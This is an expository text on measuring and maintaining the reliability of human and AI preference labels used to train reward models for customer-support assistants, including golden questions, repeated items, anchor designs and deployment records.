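An AI judge applies the same instructions to its ten-thousandth item as to its first, without fatigue. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers introduced training on AI labels in 2022, using them for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. But early AI judges were often poor substitutes for human labelers. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) found that language models without special training did 9–36% worse than ordinary reward models at predicting preferences similar to those in the reward models' training data.

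A mixture of AI and human labels can work better than either alone. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which an AI model labels everything, a reward model trained on those labels helps find likely mistakes, and people correct only those. In tests on chat replies and text summaries, people labelled just 6–7% of the data. Models trained with DPO on the corrected labels beat both those trained entirely on AI labels and those trained entirely on human labels. Applying the same human effort to randomly chosen items did not work as well. For a support team, this method would cut the labelling load by more than 90%, which could reduce fatigue more than any change to the rota. However, people would see mostly difficult cases, which are more tiring.

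Airbnb's experience suggests that AI labels might fall short in some parts of customer service. Its two automatic helpfulness evaluators each agreed with internal experts about 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues let a language model check labels about missing knowledge but not create them, because those labels depend on details of support work.

The remaining errors do more harm if they are concentrated in one type of case. Suppose support agents and an AI judge are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If the agents' errors are scattered, the reward model can still learn the correct order for every type of case. If the AI judge's errors are instead on late deliveries, which make up 10% of pairs, and it gets every one of those wrong, the reward model learns the wrong order for all of them.

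Adding other judges helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. After the same correction that reduced 1,000 annotators to 48, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a standard set of preference pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set, about safety, their average accuracy was 71%, and their majority vote was only 68% accurate. Models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from the same provider did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language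 Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but it also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Including weaker models can make judgements more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from separate companies still did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so the accuracy of each judge also matters. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a kind of model built to make decisions.

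These studies compare AI judges with one another. Human annotators also share errors, but nobody has measured how strongly their errors are correlated in customer service, so we can't assume that a team of support agents is much more varied than a set of AI judges. Agents and AI judges could also share a bias, such as a preference for warm replies. *JABER* (2026) allows for this in human-AI labelling by treating agreement as possible evidence of a shared bias as well as of a correct label.

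### When the provider changes the judge

AI judges don't get tired, but a year of labels could easily come from several of them as newer models replace older ones. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used AI models to build a large preference dataset, added newer models as annotators in the final stage to handle more complex tasks.

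A newer version of a model is not always a better judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five model updates on essay marking. All five changed how severe the marks were, and four clearly changed how well they agreed with human marks. Agreement rose when Anthropic's Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 on a kappa scale from 4.5 to 4.6.

The average score can hide such a change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. After an update to Mistral's model, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. Because 93% of scores were identical, small differences strongly affected which proposals were selected. A company that trains only on the highest-scoring replies could similarly end up with a very different dataset after such an update, even if its customers and rules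 stayed the same.

Fixing the judge to one version prevents these jumps for as long as the provider keeps that version available, but its results can still vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that rerunning a fixed version changed which model ranked first about 12% of the time with one version of Sonnet and 15% with the next.

After a new refund rule or a forced version change, a company can run the same AI judge over all its old pairs and replace every label within days. It could never ask support agents to redo a year's work. Old AI labels are therefore easier to repair than old human ones, provided the company has kept the full conversations and someone checks a sample of the new labels.

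### Rotation, breaks and other staffing remedies

Rotation, breaks and adjusted workloads are still only proposals at Airbnb, and the Setswana project's 48-hour limit for finishing a batch is only a recommendation. Researchers tested the timing of labels at Airbnb and accuracy targets for crowd workers, but neither experiment varied workload or rest. The study of Swedish nurses observed their existing breaks and did not test a new schedule.

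Rotation also yields fewer labels, because fewer people label at any one time. If a quarter of the shop's support agents label each week at the usual rate, the shop gets a quarter as many labels. By the formula above, the best window and the smallest achievable error both grow to about 1.6 times their previous size. Rotation would have to prevent a fair amount of fatigue just to offset the larger error. Agents returning after three weeks away might also need time to remember the instructions.

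A shop could test rotation with a small experiment, randomly assigning some agents to label every week and others to label one week in four. It would collect the same number of labels from each group over the same months and train a separate model on each set. If the model trained on the rotating agents' labels did better on test cases that senior staff had checked against the refund rules, rotation would be worthwhile.

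## Detecting unreliable feedback with repeated items and deployment data

A company needs to know whether its labels have got worse, and why, before it chooses between rotation, filtering and discarding old labels, because these suit different problems. It can learn part of this by giving annotators items whose correct answer it knows or items they have labelled before. Records from live support show what customers received and what happened next, but almost every worrying pattern in them also has a harmless explanation.

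### Golden questions

A golden question looks like an ordinary item but has a known answer. The coat shop could use its two coat drafts as one, because the refund rules make draft A correct. A support agent who reads everything should get nearly all of these right, and one who clicks at random should get half.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend golden questions that have clear answers and resemble the rest of the work. If two replies are equally good, choosing the "wrong" one doesn't indicate carelessness. To find clear items, they use a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, keep the pairs with the most confident predictions, and suggest that experts check the list. They tested one reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, the most confident tenth of its predictions matched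 more than 90% of the recorded preferences.

Choosing items this way is risky if the reward model is biased. A model that overrates warmth will be most certain about pairs where the warm draft has the advantage, and agents who rightly choose the plain draft will fail the test. The most certain pairs also tend to be easy, so they help detect people who aren't reading but not people who misjudge long disputes. The shop would do better to write golden questions from its refund rules, include some disputes, and make the warmer draft wrong about half the time.

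The paper's main theorem concerns a bonus paid to annotators whose estimated care, based on n golden questions, clears a threshold. If annotators' care never changed, the role of luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. But annotators who see that they are almost certain to pass can relax until they are close to the threshold again. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and that in the worst case no bonus of this kind does better. At that rate, going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

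### When annotators recognise the test

A golden question works only if people treat it like any other item. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies. Each person chose the safer of two chat replies in nine items, two of which were golden questions. The golden questions looked like the other items for half of the participants, while the rest saw an added sentence telling them that the item was an attention check and which reply to choose. Participants who answered both golden questions correctly earned a bonus worth half the basic payment.

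People who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven items, compared with 81.1% for people who failed. With the openly marked questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions therefore separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 points, compared with seven for the marked questions. But that four-point difference is less than a third of one item per person, and with 45 people in each group, chance could easily produce it.

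Recognition is a bigger problem over months, because people remember items and talk to colleagues. Suppose an agent reads 60% of pairs in January and guesses on the rest. If the answers are clear, the agent gets 80% right on both ordinary items and golden questions. By March the agent reads only 40% and gets 70% right on ordinary items. But the agent now recognises half of the golden questions and gets all of those right, so the golden score rises to 85% even though the agent has become less careful.

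Regularly replacing golden questions limits how well agents can learn them, but then the company can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the agents or from the new questions. It could keep a small part of the set fixed and compare scores on old and new questions. If agents do much better on the old ones, they have probably learned them.

### Asking the same question twice

Self-consistency monitoring measures self-agreement, so it needs no known answer. The company puts some items in an annotator's queue twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the others. Even careful people sometimes change their minds, and δ represents how often they do. The chance that both labels match is

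½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, an agent who is careful on 90% of pairs repeats 90.5% of labels, and one who is careful on 60% repeats 77%.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label a sample of the same pairs. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

½ + cη/2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first reply, and q is the chance that the expert does. If both lean 60–40 towards the same reply on every pair, c is only 0.04. The careful agent would then agree with the expert 51.8% of the time and the less careful one 51.2%. Telling them apart reliably would take about 100,000 expert checks of each agent, compared with about 110 repeated pairs.

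Liu, Wang and colleagues prove the general result that the error in an estimate of η shrinks at best in proportion to 1/(|c|√n) with n expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√n) with n repeated items. Repeated items therefore have the advantage when 1 − δ is larger than |c|.

They also calculated how many expert checks would be needed on four public preference datasets, using preference models to estimate the preference probabilities where a dataset did not include them. On three of the datasets, even a tester who knew the true probabilities would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its preferences were clear. They point out that if an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a company that can afford this many checks could have the experts do the labelling instead.

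Their comparison assumes values for δ instead of measuring it in people who labelled twice. But δ could be large on close calls, where repeats are supposed to do better. A changed label can also be an improvement, as many seemed to be in the study of social influence techniques.

The model also uses the second label to check the first, although the agent may be just as careless the second time. If each reading is careful with probability 0.6, the labels match only 66% of the time, and a company using the formula would conclude that the agent was careful on 36% of pairs.

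Habits cause the opposite error, making unreliable feedback look reliable. An agent who always clicks the warmer draft without reading the details will label repeated items the same way every time. Golden questions in which the warmer draft breaks a rule would expose this habit, but randomizing the order of the drafts would not.

### An anchor design for three kinds of change

A low score on either test suggests a problem with an annotator, but the company also needs to know how much of a change in its labels comes from the annotators, the cases or the rules. The coat shop could separate these causes with three comparisons.

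Every month, regular agents would relabel the same anchor items, each stored with the customer's file and the refund rules that applied at the time. The agents and a fresh panel of employees who do not normally label would both label the same random sample of the month's new cases. Senior staff would then check some of these labels against the current rules.

| What changed | Anchor items | New cases, compared with the fresh panel | Expert review |
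|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Choices shift or agreement falls | Regular agents move away from the panel | Regular agents make more errors, the panel does not |
| The cases | No change | Both groups find new cases harder | More close calls in both groups |
| The correct answer | No change if agents apply the stored rule | The panel applies the new rule, while some regular agents may not | Some labels follow the old rule |

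Suppose agreement between pairs of agents falls by eight points on new cases but only two on anchors:

| Agreement between two people | January | March | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular agents, new cases | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| Regular agents, anchor items | 84% | 82% | −2 |
| Fresh panel, new cases | 84% | 79% | −5 |

Based on the panel's figures, harder cases appear to account for about five points. Based on the anchors, changes in the agents appear to account for about two. Senior staff review 100 of the regular agents' disagreements in March and find four in which one agent applied an old rule about sale items. Since the agents disagreed on 24% of cases, the old rule accounts for disagreement on about 1% of all cases, which is roughly the remaining point. Giving everyone a week off from labelling would therefore do little. The shop should look at what makes the new cases difficult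 and remind its agents of the sale rule.

With 1,100 comparisons per figure, the two-point fall on anchors has a margin of error of about three points, so the agents may not have changed at all. The subtraction also assumes that tired agents lose as much agreement on anchors as on new cases. If the anchors are mostly short, easy questions, a tired agent could still get them right while skimming long disputes, so the anchor set should contain both kinds of case.

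The shop also needs to record which draft agents choose, because agreement can stay at 84% while all the agents drift towards warm replies together. Comparing each agent's choices with their own January labels would show this drift. Newcomers on the fresh panel can also bring a different standard, as one did in the study of stigmatising posts. If every panel receives the same briefing, the month-to-month change in agreement between the panel and the regular agents is more informative than the level in any one month.

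In live support, staff would easily recognise an anchor because no customer would be waiting for a reply. The shop could instead mix anchors with colleagues' recently closed cases in a separate queue. The timing experiment of Zhao and colleagues suggests the delay may do little harm. But judging a colleague's case is harder than judging one's own, so the shop should expect lower agreement in this queue from the start.

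### How many anchor labels it takes

Suppose that agents choose the settled answer on 80% of anchors and the shop wants to detect a fall to 75%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the number of labels it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.75. This gives about 1,100. Airbnb's 40 agents labelled about 440 cases a day between them. If 5% of these were anchors, the team would label 22 anchors a day and need 50 working days for each period. A month of 21 working days would provide only about 460 labels, enough to detect a fall of eight points but not five.

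Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. Detecting a move from 50% to 53% in favour of warm replies takes about 4,350 labels in each period, or nearly 200 working days at the same rate. Training can magnify a shift of this size considerably. Anchors can catch a serious decline in care, but a team of this size could miss a small bias for a year or more.

The formula treats every label as independent, but labels from the same agent tend to be similar. The design effect that reduced 1,000 annotators to 48 applies here, with each agent as a cluster. If the correlation between labels from the same agent is 0.01, the team needs about 1,500 labels per period, or 68 working days. At 0.02, it needs about 2,400, or 109 days. At 0.05, 40 agents could never provide enough, because no matter how many labels each agent gave, together they would carry no more information than 800 independent ones.

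Comparing each agent with their own earlier answers avoids much of this problem, since lasting differences between agents cancel out. It can also reduce the number of labels needed. If 10% of answers change from right to wrong between two periods and 5% change from wrong to right, about 470 repeated answers, roughly a month's worth, are enough to detect the five-point fall in accuracy. This reduction would be lost if agents repeated their earlier answers from memory. The shop would also need more agents if some declined much more than others.

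In Airbnb's timing experiment, choosing between drafts took a median of 1.3 minutes and a mean of four, so 1,100 anchor labels would take about 24 hours by the median or 74 by the mean. The mean is the right figure for estimating the total unless the longest times were really interruptions. Agents would also need time to read each stored case, whereas they already know the cases they are handling. The panel's review of 100 labels would add about 17 hours if a senior employee takes ten minutes to check each one against the rules. Over those 50 days, the shop would also collect 1,100 fewer labels on new cases, or 5% of its supply.

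### What deployment records add

Companies already keep records of much of what happens before and after a case is labeled. These records take little effort to examine and cover every case, whereas anchors cover only a few. Each can point to a fault, but only ambiguously.

| Record | Fault it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | Agents have stopped reading the drafts | Practice, or drafts with one obvious difference |
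| Runs of identical choices | Agents click the same option out of habit | Several similar cases arrived in a row |
| Preferred draft compared with the reply sent | Agents label carelessly | The agent found a courier note after labelling |
| Edits before sending | Fewer edits because agents send drafts unread | Fewer edits because the drafts have improved |
| Repeat contacts | Agents approve replies that solve nothing | A courier strike has delayed parcels |
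| Reversed refunds | Agents approve promises that break the rules | The warehouse found new evidence about the coat |
| Accuracy of a frozen reward model on each new batch | Agents' standards have shifted | A new version of the assistant writes different drafts |

Time per label is weak evidence by itself, since speed was unrelated to agreement among the Setswana annotators. The longer runs in that study could have come from a change in the tweets. Runs are easier to interpret when software puts the two drafts in random order. If an agent chooses by content, their left and right choices should then look like coin flips, with an average run of two. A careful agent who labels 2,500 pairs a year should still have two or three runs of ten or more on the same side by chance, so a single long run doesn't justify accusing anyone.

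Zhao and colleagues list edits among the measures they would like to use in future, along with customer satisfaction, time to resolution and the adoption rate. Edits may fall because the drafts have improved or because agents are reading them less. To help tell which, the shop could have senior staff read a random sample of the drafts that agents sent unchanged. Agents are probably reading less if the share with errors is rising, while a falling share probably means better drafts.

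A frozen reward model is a copy that engineers stop training and test on each new batch. Its accuracy may drop only because the assistant has changed to a new version, as may have happened at Meta. To check, the shop could also score its anchors with the frozen model. The model's scores for those fixed drafts stay the same, so a change in accuracy on anchors can only come from the agents' choices. If accuracy falls on new cases but holds on anchors, the drafts or the rules are more likely causes.

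Outcomes also vary with the season. To account for this, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance randomly divided users between the old and new assistants and ran the test for a complete business cycle. A January rush would affect both groups in such a test, whereas a shop that compared January with March could mistake the end of the rush for an improvement. In the ByteDance test, the share of conversations passed to a human fell by 6.1% in community support and 7.1% in livestream support.

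Several bad signs together are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they seem if they share a cause. In a week of late parcels, agents are busier and label faster, more customers contact the shop again, and the shop grants more refunds it had first refused. All three records would look worse even if the agents' judgement had not changed. Customer surveys would probably look worse too, partly because different customers would answer them.

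### Finding the date of a change

Engineers use change-point detection to look for the date when a series shifted. In the simplest version, they split the series at every possible date, compare the averages before and after, and choose the date with the largest difference relative to random error.

Suppose the shop collects 50 labels a day for 60 days. Agents choose the warmer draft 50% of the time on the first 40 days and 56% on the last 20, a gap of 3.1 standard errors. That would be strong evidence if the shop had picked day 40 in advance, for example because a new version of the assistant went live that evening, but it is weaker if the shop picked day 40 because it had the largest gap of 59 possible dates. To account for searching over dates, engineers can shuffle the days a few thousand times, find the largest gap in standard errors in each shuffled series, and see how often it exceeds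 3.1. Shuffling assumes that neighbouring days are no more alike than distant ones, so a single difficult week can still cause a false alarm.

A method designed to detect a single sudden break will also tend to report one when the change is gradual. If the share rose steadily from 50% to 56% over the 60 days, the best dividing line would fall near the middle, and someone would probably wrongly attribute the rise to an event that week.

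Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for change points in labels around events such as new instructions, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policies, though they do not specify a method. The date of a change point narrows the list of possible causes, but it cannot separate events that happened together. If the shop releases a new assistant and a new refund rule on 1 March, either could explain a shift in the labels on that date. Releasing the assistant to half of the agents a week early would help separate the two, since a shift caused by the assistant should appear in that half first.

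No published study appears to show how far anchor agreement, edits or any of these other measures can fall before a support assistant gets worse, so there is no sound basis for a general alarm level. Meta's ceiling on win rates, for example, came from one failed release. A company can instead set its own alarm levels, based on how much each measure normally varies in quiet months and how many false alarms it is willing to investigate. This keeps the number of alarms manageable but does not show that smaller changes are safe.

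### Auditing the annotators' state

Companies rarely record strain on annotators, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing their hypothesis with substitute measures: the recent share of distressing conversations, session length and the gaps between labels. Once researchers account for topic, model version and instructions, preference drift that follows exposure to distressing material would support the hypothesis, while stable preferences would count against it.

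Their detailed protocol examines models' replies instead of people's labels. Researchers collect at least five replies to each of 200 prompts, divided equally between traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They then measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. If strained annotators rewarded immediate validation, this pattern should be strong on distressing prompts and close to normal on neutral ones. A model that has simply learned to be warm should be warmer on all the prompts.

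Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to test how well their measures work in a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, from successive stages of training. Any link to strained annotators would be especially weak here because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tülu's preference training. The audit has not been tested on records of individual annotators. They would also need such records to test their most direct prediction, that a preference for validating replies grows with exposure.

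A support company could come closer to testing that prediction than outside researchers can, because it knows who labelled what, how long they had been at work and which customers they had just dealt with. It could also improve on the proposal by showing the same anchors at random times during a shift. Agents would then judge the same drafts early and late, so harder cases arriving in the evening could not explain a difference in their choices. To learn whether angry customers matter more than hours worked, the company would have to compare agents with similar shifts but different queues, ideally where software assigned the conversations at random.

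### Late outcomes, unsent drafts and watched workers

If the shop counts repeat contacts for two weeks but retrains weekly, outcomes arrive too late for the next version. It could hold back refund labels until the two weeks are over, but that makes them older. If the correct preference moved by one point a week, the wait would add two points of lag. An easier precaution is to record which labels went into each version. If refunds from one week turn out badly, engineers can remove that week's labels and retrain from the last version that did not use them. Anchors give an earlier warning, so the shop can use outcomes mainly to confirm or correct the anchor results.

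Logs also cover only the replies that agents sent, so they don't show how a customer would have reacted to a different draft. Comparing customers who received different kinds of reply can be very misleading. Suppose there are as many angry customers as calm ones, and agents send a plain reply to 80% of the angry customers and 20% of the calm ones, and a warm reply to the rest. If 40% of angry customers and 10% of calm ones contact the company again whichever reply they receive, the return rate is 34% after plain replies and 16% after warm ones. Plain replies appear to more than double the return rate, even though the wording made no difference.

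Sorting customers by mood would solve the problem in this example, but agents also respond to things that the software does not record. When both drafts follow the rules, the shop could have the software choose at random which one to send in a small share of cases. This would show how customers react to warmth without the influence of agents' choices. It would be wrong to send customers false promises to collect data, so the shop has to rely on expert review for drafts that break a rule.

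Monitoring also changes the behaviour it measures, especially if pay depends on the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a pass-or-fail bonus with pay proportional to the monitored score. Under both schemes, the company loses something because it cannot observe care directly. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked items, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. They prove that no pay scheme beats the 1/n rate. They assume that annotators can choose only how careful to be, but real agents can also raise a self-consistency score by adopting a simple habit, such as always choosing the shorter draft. The agent in the earlier example who was careful on 90% of pairs would score 90.5%, while the one with the habit would score 100% and earn more.

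Individual scores are also too noisy to justify rewards or punishments. With 460 anchors a month, each of 40 agents would label 11 or 12. If every agent had a true accuracy of 80%, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one got five or fewer out of 11 right. A manager who saw that score would probably take the agent off labelling, even though the agent was as accurate as the others.

Time per click, shift patterns and error rates are personal data about employees, and the rules on collecting them differ between countries. The anchor design requires linking each person's labels over time, but the shop can replace names with codes and show managers only whole-team results. With 40 agents, someone could still work out whose code is whose from the shift times, so the shop should restrict access to the detailed records. It should also tell agents that the queue contains repeated items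 and how it will use them, as Liu, Cai and colleagues told their participants to expect a check. Agents have less reason to memorise the anchors or share the answers if a wrong answer on an anchor cannot cost them money.
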